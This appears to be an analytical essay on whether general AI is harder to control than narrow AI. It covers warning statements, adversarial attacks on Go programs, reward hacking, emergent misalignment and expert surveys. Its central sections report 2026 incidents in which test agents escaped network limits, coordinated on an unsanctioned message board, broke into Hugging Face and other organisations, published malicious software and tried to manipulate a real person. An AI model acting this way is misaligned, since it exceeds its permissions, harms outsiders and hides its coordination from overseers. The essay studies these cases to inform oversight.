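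The table shows which properties of AI each of these statements treats as a source of danger:

| Statement | Breadth | Capability | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | No | Yes | No |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Saunders's testimony, 2024 | Only through the term "AGI" | Yes | No |
| Aguirre's essay, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
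| Suleyman's essay, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | No | Yes | Partly, as AI takes over AI research |

None of these statements warns that a weak system would be hard to control just because it was general, and Aguirre puts a small language model among the least problematic kinds of AI.

### Critics of the warnings

Objections to the *Statement on Superintelligence* were mostly about policy. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued that a worldwide ban would need a global body with enormous power, which might be worse than the risk it was meant to prevent. He was especially troubled by the condition that superintelligence be proven safe first, because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under it. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan agreed with Ball and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

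Supporters replied that people can endorse a goal before working out the details. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, said that campaigners called for a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to enforce, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence.

Nine months later Ball, by then working at OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He wrote that he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for one would be negligent. He had not necessarily changed his mind about control, since a person can reasonably support the preparations proposed in *Pacing the Frontier* without supporting the prohibition proposed in the earlier statement.

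Yann LeCun disagrees more fundamentally. He rejects the idea that generality makes AI uncontrollable, because he thinks engineers could build guardrails into the design of a general system. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that he has also criticized Amodei for warning about AGI while building it. That raises a fair question about Amodei's motives, but it doesn't show whether the warnings are correct.

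### Who benefits

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called Anthropic's safety alerts a "sales pitch" and a "scare tactic" to promote its products, according to The Daily Wire, a conservative news site. Telling investors that a product might soon be too powerful to control does suggest that it is powerful, but a company that did so only to impress them would be taking a considerable financial risk. Sacks himself called for a freeze on Anthropic's multi-billion-dollar share offering until someone had investigated "whistleblower" claims.

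Companies also have a commercial reason to support *Pacing the Frontier*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among AI developers that progress may need to slow, but that any company that slowed down alone would lose out. A rule that applied to everyone would keep a cautious company from losing customers to a reckless one. It would also help a leading company keep its lead. In the two months before the letter, the US government had suspended some of Anthropic's models and delayed one of OpenAI's, so companies may simply have wanted more predictable rules.

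Suleyman also had a commercial interest. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) explains that Microsoft's deal with OpenAI had limited what he could build. His essay introduced the new team that would use the company's freedom from those limits, and ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. A promise of safer superintelligence could help Microsoft stand out from its rivals. But *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability, which could lose it sales if it keeps its word.

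Campaign groups benefit from appearing to speak for a whole field. In the press release for the *Statement on Superintelligence*, Tegmark said that "experts want to ban it". Some do, but a list of supporters can't show that experts in general agree. Critics have interests too. LeCun promotes a rival way of building AI, and Sacks belongs to an administration that has resisted regulation. People on either side may still be sincere, since those who fear AI tend to join safety groups and those who don't are more comfortable promoting it.

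News coverage favours the most dramatic opinions. Bloomberg's headline about superintelligence named Prince Harry before Hinton, and Huamani's headline quotes the accusation of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic had more than 5,500 employees on LinkedIn that summer, but a researcher who keeps working there because they think its models are probably controllable doesn't make the news.

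## Does the record of real systems justify more confidence in narrow ones?

Aguirre's example of a "very controllable" system was AlphaGo, which can only play Go. Researchers have trained opponents that reliably beat similar programs, even though those opponents are weaker than a human amateur. General-purpose systems have a shorter but more alarming record. In July 2026, AI agents taking security tests broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests.

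### Beating superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of their opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang's team trained a second program, the attacker, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could look up the copy's move in any position but could not see the numbers inside its neural network. It trained only on its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo without becoming a strong Go player.

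The team's first attacker got KataGo to pass its turn too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead, although its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The team then gave KataGo a hand-written rule about when to pass, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the protected version, and it found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The attacker also beat the original KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games, even when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions before each move. The team estimates that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes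 over an hour per move even on a high-end home computer.

KataGo constantly estimates its chance of winning. In the games it lost, the estimate typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture. Someone using that estimate to monitor KataGo would have had almost no warning.

Training the second attacker took a lot of computation, about 14% as much as training KataGo, but its attack was easy to copy. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

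Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already tried one of them, adding positions from the ring attack to the program's training. For another, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. They also built a Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the usual type was to blame. They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

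| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on examples of the attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

Looking further ahead helps KataGo, but the table doesn't show exactly how much, because each row involves a different attacker and the first two also involve different versions of KataGo. The attacker in the third row won only 4% of games once KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the same research, describes an attacker whose win rate fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move instead of 4,096.

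Training also worked well against attacks already used against KataGo, and the original ring attacker no longer won any games against its newer versions. But a slightly different ring could beat them again, whereas human novices can easily learn to defend against the whole family of attacks. A search of arXiv in October 2026 found no later study reporting a lasting defence.

These results give good reason to doubt that a narrow system will behave as intended just because it is narrow and highly skilled. Go should be an easy case, because its rules are exact and the attacker can only place stones or pass. Tseng and colleagues conclude that systems for open-ended tasks will probably be harder to make robust, so their results are no reason to trust general-purpose systems more. KataGo's losses don't show that its operators lacked control, since anyone running it could still have closed the program.

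### A boat race with the wrong reward

Narrow systems can also fail without an opponent if their designers reward the wrong thing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent from about a decade ago that played a boat-racing game. The agent earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it learned to hit the same few targets repeatedly and never finished the race.

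An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a boat that completes the course in two minutes hits 40 targets worth 10 points each and scores 400, and that three of the targets sit close together and reappear every five seconds. A boat that circles those three for two minutes makes 24 loops at 30 points each and scores 720, so a system trained to maximise points should circle.

The boat's designers wanted it to win races, but unlike the designers of a Go program, they rewarded something other than winning. So even a narrow task can be badly specified. The mistake was harmless because the agent couldn't act outside the game.

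### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI mentions the boat because it considers the same problem, reward hacking, a main cause of a much more serious incident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's platform for sharing AI models and data.

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use the flaw to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products. Most of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

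Some of the 898 tasks were impossible, and there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% were among those 198. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. They found ways onto the internet and set up an unauthorised message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into one other outside service.

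METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

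METR found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Early reports, such as one by Fortune (2026), had said they were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's data. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to reject flags obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

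The 700 agents shouldn't be counted as 700 independent failures, because they influenced one another. One agent wrote that it should not cause unauthorised harm to real systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Other agents in the same set of tests read the message board, called the attack unethical and refused to join.

OpenAI could stop the agents at any point, but it took weeks to realise that it needed to. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alarm led staff to the ExploitGym test, but they decided that they didn't need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such missed signs. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

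The missing safeguards probably made a large difference. OpenAI later found that the tendency to break into infrastructure during this test could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. Both findings come from OpenAI's own analysis after the event, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that the outside investigators didn't assess the safeguards.

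METR's exact counts are also uncertain, because its investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. But both investigations found that the agents under investigation attacked Hugging Face and that nobody had told them to.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Across six of these runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

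A mistake by Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the internet connection open, so the Claude models didn't have to escape from anything. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. They had their usual safety training but not the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its products.

Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

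- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. It had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Part of its evidence was that the computer's clock showed the year 2026.
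- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That is reasonable for the first stage of each run, when the model was attacking what it had been told was a simulation, but much less convincing for Opus 4.7's later actions. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in blaming the set-up rather than its models. The company cautiously suggests that newer models may behave better, since only the newest of the three stopped, but one run is very little evidence.

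The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in late July. In ten of 122 tests, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and that no agent broke out of its sandbox. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to manipulate a volunteer who maintained a project there. The programmer Simon Willison quotes AISI's technical paper, which reports that the agents' attempts failed and that AISI knows of no resulting harm. AISI is unsure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

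Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but the rate varied widely between models. Only two of the seven models AISI tested took unsanctioned actions, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19, in nine runs. If AISI had divided the runs evenly, each model would have had about 17, and Mythos 5 would have misbehaved in more than half of its runs.

The conditions differed considerably between the three cases:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
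|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got round the block | Open by mistake | Deliberately allowed |
| Filters against misuse | Off | Off | Off |
| Extent | About 700 of tens of thousands of agents | 6 of 141,006 runs | 10 of 122 runs |
| Outcome | Break-ins at Hugging Face and one other service | Break-ins at three organisations | Failed attempts, no known harm |

All three cases were hacking tests, in which developers ask a model to break into something. An agent attacking a practice target can cause a real incident just by choosing the wrong target, whereas an agent that drafts letters would have to do something quite unlike its job. The three cases are therefore poor evidence about how often general-purpose agents misbehave in ordinary work.

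### A narrow use does not make a general model narrow

Each ExploitGym agent had a narrow task, which was to exploit one flaw in one program. But its abilities and access were broad, so the task did little to limit what it did. Training a general model for one task doesn't necessarily make it narrow either.

Developers often adapt a general model by "fine-tuning" it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chatbots to write insecure code without warning the user. Some of the models then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this surprising side effect emergent misalignment.

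In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) measured how fine-tuning changed a model's internal activity, both on prompts like the training examples and on unrelated test questions. The two sets of changes overlapped to a moderate or high degree. This suggests that what the model learns from the narrow task isn't separate from the rest of its behavior.

The team also tried different training schedules, but none clearly taught the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere. A fine-tuned model could answer some unrelated questions badly and others normally. The model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict which answers would suffer, so developers might be able to use it to decide what to test.

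A company might fine-tune a general model to draft a hospital's discharge letters and then use the same model to answer patients' questions. If the training letters contained bad medical advice, the model might become less trustworthy on other subjects too, and tests on letters alone would miss the change. Emergent misalignment experiments typically use deliberately harmful examples, so they don't show that ordinary fine-tuning has this effect, but the letters' narrow purpose doesn't rule it out. KataGo is different because more training on Go positions can only change how it plays Go.

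Researchers' trust in narrow systems, where it exists, shouldn't automatically extend to narrow products built on general models. A hospital using such a product would be safer if it restricted what the software could do, for example by only letting it draft letters for a doctor to approve.

### Comparing the two records

Comparing systems by the number of failures divided by the number of attempts gives an absurd result. KataGo lost 97.3% of its games against the ring attacker, while Claude broke into real systems in 0.004% of the runs that Anthropic reviewed, which would make the Go program more than 20,000 times as hard to control as Claude.

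The figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues searched for an opponent that could beat KataGo and then counted how often it won, so their figure describes the worst case. KataGo beats almost everyone else. Anthropic reviewed tests that it had run for another purpose. A lost game is also much less serious than a break-in.

Nobody keeps a count of failures per use that covers both narrow and general-purpose systems. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents, and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records all three of Anthropic's cases in a single entry. A register like this can show that an incident happened, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of times people used similar systems safely. It also misses incidents that nobody notices. Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations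 that Claude broke into by the time of its announcement, and neither had detected the intrusion.

It is fairer to compare systems by how far their failures can spread, and on that measure the record favours narrow ones. KataGo and the boat agent failed badly at their tasks, but they could do nothing else. The agents in the July incidents took actions that were not part of any task, against people who had never agreed to take part. Mythos 5 needed an account to publish its package, so it looked for a phone number, then for money to pay for one, and finally for a free email service. A program that could only search software for flaws could not have done this.

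Staying within a task doesn't make a system safe. A self-driving car that fails to recognise a pedestrian can kill her, and Wang and colleagues warn that weaknesses like KataGo's could have dire consequences in cars or automated trading. A narrow system's failure can also have effects far beyond the system itself, as in the flash crash of 2010. By contrast, no one is known to have died in the July incidents.

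Access may also explain much of the difference people attribute to breadth. A computer worm does little more than copy itself from machine to machine, yet it can spread to computers its author never meant to reach. A general-purpose chatbot that can only display text can't break into anything by itself. Breadth made the July agents more resourceful, but they could reach outside systems only because they could run commands and had found, or been given, a route to the internet.

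The July incidents are still relevant despite the test conditions. Because safeguards were missing, the incidents probably exaggerate the danger from released products. But developers test models before release to find out what they can do, so they will keep running powerful agents under unusual conditions. OpenAI's agents had also been misusing its systems since May during training, which is a routine part of building a model. Both companies had believed that their test environments were sealed.

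More cases may emerge as other organisations check their records. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed incidents on the same day as AISI. The Decoder reports that METR has proposed questions for investigators to answer about each incident, including which safeguards were active and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. Answering the same questions each time would make the incidents easier to compare. To compare them with the record of narrow systems, researchers would also need to know how often each kind of system runs without trouble.

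## Why do researchers disagree about control?

Researchers can study the same AI systems and still disagree about whether people will be able to control more advanced ones. Severin Field surveyed experts to find out why. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* concludes that experts tend to see AI as either a "controllable tool" or an "uncontrollable agent", and that some of the confidence comes from not knowing the research on AI safety. The survey data show two loose groups of beliefs, but they don't show that unfamiliarity with the research makes people confident.

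### Tools and agents in Field's survey

Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 responded. Most of the people he invited had published at NeurIPS. He also contacted about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn connections, and AI safety researchers who had taken part in the fellowship that funded his work.

He based his nine statements on 42 interviews with AI experts, using a language model to extract their objections to worrying about AI. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last three columns give each group's average:

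| Statement (some shortened) | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
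| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that people should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

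Field then calculated how strongly the answers to different statements correlated, and drew a diagram linking statements whose answers had a correlation of at least 0.25. People who thought AIs would be tools also tended to think that operators could always turn them off and that the risks were overstated. These beliefs make up the "controllable tool" cluster. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected AIs to have drives for self-preservation also tended to think that researchers should be concerned.

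A correlation of 0.25 is fairly weak. If half of the respondents agreed with each of two statements, 62.5% of them would have given the same answer to both, compared with 50% by chance. Some correlations follow partly from the wording, since someone who thinks AIs will have no drives can hardly expect drives for self-preservation to emerge. The diagram also included only the statements with the strongest correlations.

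The clusters are groups of statements, not people. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the answers are, was 1.07 for the statement that AIs will be tools. It would have been 2 if respondents had split evenly between strong agreement and strong disagreement, which means many must have answered near the middle.

Safety researchers disagreed with academics much more about the off switch (a gap of 1.64 points) than about whether AIs will develop drives (0.36 points). This suggests that many academics expect some drive for self-preservation but think people could turn the system off anyway.

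But the safety group was very small. Field puts it at 9% of the 111 respondents, or about ten people, but all nine of the group's averages are exact multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. If so, at least five of the seven strongly disagreed that people can always turn AIs off, and none agreed. Most of the group came from a single fellowship, so they may have learned the same arguments from the same teachers.

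The statements also don't separate narrow AI from general AI. Field defined AGI for his respondents, but the off-switch statement refers only to "our AIs". Someone thinking of a spam filter could agree with it and someone thinking of a superintelligence could disagree, even if they hold the same views. One respondent complained that people wrongly assume warnings of catastrophe are "talking exclusively about LLMs", the large language models behind chatbots.

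### Does unfamiliarity cause confidence?

Field asked respondents how well they knew several AI safety concepts. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence, the theory that very different goals lead to similar intermediate ones, at least fairly well. Field also asked about scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among respondents who knew this concept at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

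Field suggests that learning about AI safety makes people less confident that AI can be controlled. But people who already doubt that AI is controllable have more reason to read about the subject, and some make a career of it, which would produce the same correlation even if reading never changed anyone's mind.

For a rough estimate of how much the safety researchers alone could matter, suppose 20 respondents knew scalable oversight well and three of them agreed with the off-switch statement, which gives Field's 15%. If all seven safety researchers were among the 20 and none of them agreed, leaving them out would raise the share to three in 13, or 23%. The gap with everyone else would shrink from 26 points to 18, which could easily be due to chance with only 13 people on one side.

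Field also found that the more concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic would make the same mistake by arguing from this that fear of AI comes from not understanding how it works.

### What happens when people study the arguments

A better test is to expose people to the arguments and see whether they change their minds. Field did this on a small scale by giving each respondent one of four short texts at random:

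- an excerpt by Stuart Russell about the difficulty of aligning AI
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning mostly about other technologies
- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, for comparison, which didn't mention AGI or extinction.

Respondents rated the nine statements again afterwards. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Five minutes is also probably too short for anyone to learn a field's research. Still, the result does not support the idea that sceptics change their minds as soon as they hear the arguments.

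A longer presentation had more effect on a different audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes the Harvard event of March 2026, where Nate Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, spent about 35 discussing objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions. Of about 180 attendees, 89 estimated the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment both before and after the event.

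The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, although 61% of people didn't change their answer. Those who knew least about the subject changed most:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

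Before the event, people's familiarity with AI risk did not correlate significantly with their estimates. If unfamiliarity caused confidence, the newcomers should have been the least worried. But people who know little about AI risk and choose to attend a talk with that title are probably more worried than other newcomers, so the audience is a poor test of Field's idea.

The rise among newcomers is hard to interpret too. Nobody heard a comparable talk by a sceptic, so newcomers might have moved towards the view of whichever speaker they heard. Some may have felt pressure to agree. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study themselves. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any subject. The study shows that a talk can influence interested members of the public, but it is weak evidence about why AI researchers disagree.

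The most intensive attempt took place in April and May 2023, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks (*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 2024). The worried group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting events, and only two were specialists.

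The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, debated by video and learned to summarise each other's arguments well. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

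This is much stronger evidence against the unfamiliarity explanation than Field's reading experiment, at least for superforecasters. After 80 hours, the sceptics understood the arguments for concern and still found them unpersuasive.

However, the project didn't directly measure confidence in control. The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an almost total collapse lasting at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive and the economy intact would not count. Ryan Greenblatt objected to this definition in a comment because he thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

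The two groups' estimates were much closer when the organisers asked about a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being. The sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The failure to converge may not be unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* studied researchers in other adversarial collaborations and found that about 34% reported changing their beliefs, 24% did not, and 41% said it was complicated. Neither side has an obviously better record. According to *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an online reference page from You On AI Field Guide, a 2025 follow-up to a larger forecasting contest found that superforecasters and specialists had both badly underestimated near-term progress in AI.

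### Where the arguments diverge

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for the source of the disagreement by using language models to extract arguments about AI's risks from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme, released between 2018 and March 2026. The models compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and classified the "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else.

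| Type of root disagreement | Share | Example (partly invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | Would many well-behaved AI systems be able to contain a bad one? |
| Forecast | 25.7% | Will capabilities grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up? |
| Factual | 19.0% | Have people always found countermeasures to new technologies in time? |
| Values | 11.1% | Is it acceptable for AI to replace humanity? |
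| Definitions | 4.0% | What counts as superintelligence? |

LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and people to develop defences as it does. Yampolskiy thinks any guarantee about a system that keeps modifying itself will eventually fail, and that people will get no second chance.

Only one guest argued for optimism on the grounds that narrow systems can be verified and controlled. Ten guests argued that there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and five argued that AI would lack the drives that evolution gave people.

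Podcast guests are not a sample of AI researchers, and many don't work on AI. The method also relies on language models to fill in what speakers leave unsaid. But the results are consistent with those of the adversarial collaboration, whose participants also disagreed mainly about what will happen and why, not about whether extinction would be bad.

### Different systems and different dates

Differing definitions may explain more of the disagreement in surveys than on podcasts, because a guest has hours to explain what she means by AGI, while a survey respondent has one line. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes how the terms keep changing, with some companies now treating AGI as a stage toward superintelligence.

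People can also interpret a question about risk differently even when they agree on what AGI is. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides that nobody knows about. Someone asked how confident she is that a star *will* come up might answer 1/6, because only one side definitely has one. If asked whether a star *could* come up, she might answer 4/6. Two researchers with identical knowledge of AI might likewise give very different probabilities of losing control of it.

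Asking researchers about a system described in detail, like the hospital's insulin system, could test whether different definitions explain the disagreement. If they do, most of the disagreement should disappear when everyone answers about the same system. If researchers still disagree, they must have different beliefs about how the system would behave or what people could do about it.

Expectations about timing also differ. Safety researchers in Field's survey were much more likely to think existing methods could produce AGI. In the University College London survey, respondents who worried about control were also more likely to expect AGI. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

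Yet both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically important fields by 2100. They disagreed much more about how quickly AI would go from there to dominating the world. A survey could ask researchers to assume that a specific system exists in 2030 and then estimate the chance of losing control of it. If dates are the main reason they disagree, the sceptics' answers should rise close to everyone else's. If their answers remain low, the sceptics must have another reason for confidence.

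### Whether future AI will have goals

Some optimists think advanced AI won't try to escape control because it won't want anything. They argue that people seek power because natural selection favoured those who did, but engineers design AI and needn't include such drives. Pessimists reply that AI could still have a reason to avoid shutdown because of instrumental convergence, the tendency of different goals to lead to the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

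Researchers could test successive models in situations where nobody has told them to protect themselves. If stronger models resist shutdown more often, even when resisting doesn't help with their assigned task, that would suggest that self-protective drives can emerge without anyone designing them. If models resist only when their instructions reward it, or stop resisting with better training, the optimists would have a stronger case.

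The adversarial collaboration looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would change their minds. Even so, the organisers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

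In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents took harmful actions that nobody had requested, but they did not copy themselves or resist shutdown. Asking the same 22 people for new estimates would be useful. If a sceptic became more worried without expecting AGI any sooner, they had probably been assuming that AI would not have goals of its own, or that people could contain it.

### AI as a normal technology

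Some researchers are confident that AI can be controlled, whatever goals it might have, because they see it as an ordinary technology rather than a separate species. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which also transformed society. They present this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI.

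They expect AI's largest effects to take decades, because inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting organisations to adopt them are separate stages that each take time. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that people and organisations will keep control, and that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs. They consider superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, an incoherent idea.

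In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the commentator dkalish argues that the disagreement centers on whether a more capable AI system will almost inevitably become more powerful. People who fear superintelligence assume it will, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't, because a system's power also depends on what people let it do. For example, a simple program that controls a bank's payments has more power than a brilliant one that can only write reports.

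Narayanan and Kapoor recommend safeguards such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and "least privilege", the rule that a system should have only the access its task requires. Engineers use much the same methods for narrow systems, so Narayanan and Kapoor's view directly challenges the idea that general AI needs a fundamentally different kind of control.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes most of this. The group, which forecasts AI progress, doubts that advanced AI will spread slowly or that its development has strict speed limits. It also denies that control is enough without alignment.

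Evidence about adoption so far is mixed. UK financial firms have been as cautious as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but coding agents have spread much faster. The Hugging Face attack doesn't settle the disagreement either, because better safeguards might well have stopped it, but OpenAI missed several warning signs.

Researchers could test Narayanan and Kapoor's view of control separately from the belief that AI won't have goals. Developers could train a model to pursue a harmful aim, put it in a realistic simulated company with the recommended safeguards, and measure how often it does damage before anyone stops it. They could then repeat the test with stronger models. If the safeguards kept working, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about control even if advanced AI turns out to have dangerous goals. If the safeguards became less effective with each generation, alignment would matter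 more.

### Jobs, training and temperament

The financial interests of AI companies and safety groups could also shape what their researchers believe.

Koçak and colleagues found some differences between professions, but they included all the AI risks that guests discussed, such as unemployment. Industry leaders' odds of reaching an optimistic rather than a neutral conclusion were about 1.5 times those of academics. Technical staff in industry were no more optimistic than academics, but their odds of being pessimistic rather than neutral were about half as high. In Field's survey, the 14 or so industry respondents were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, but slightly less inclined to think that people could always turn AIs off or that safety work was a waste of time. If self-interest alone explained these views, the answers would be more consistent.

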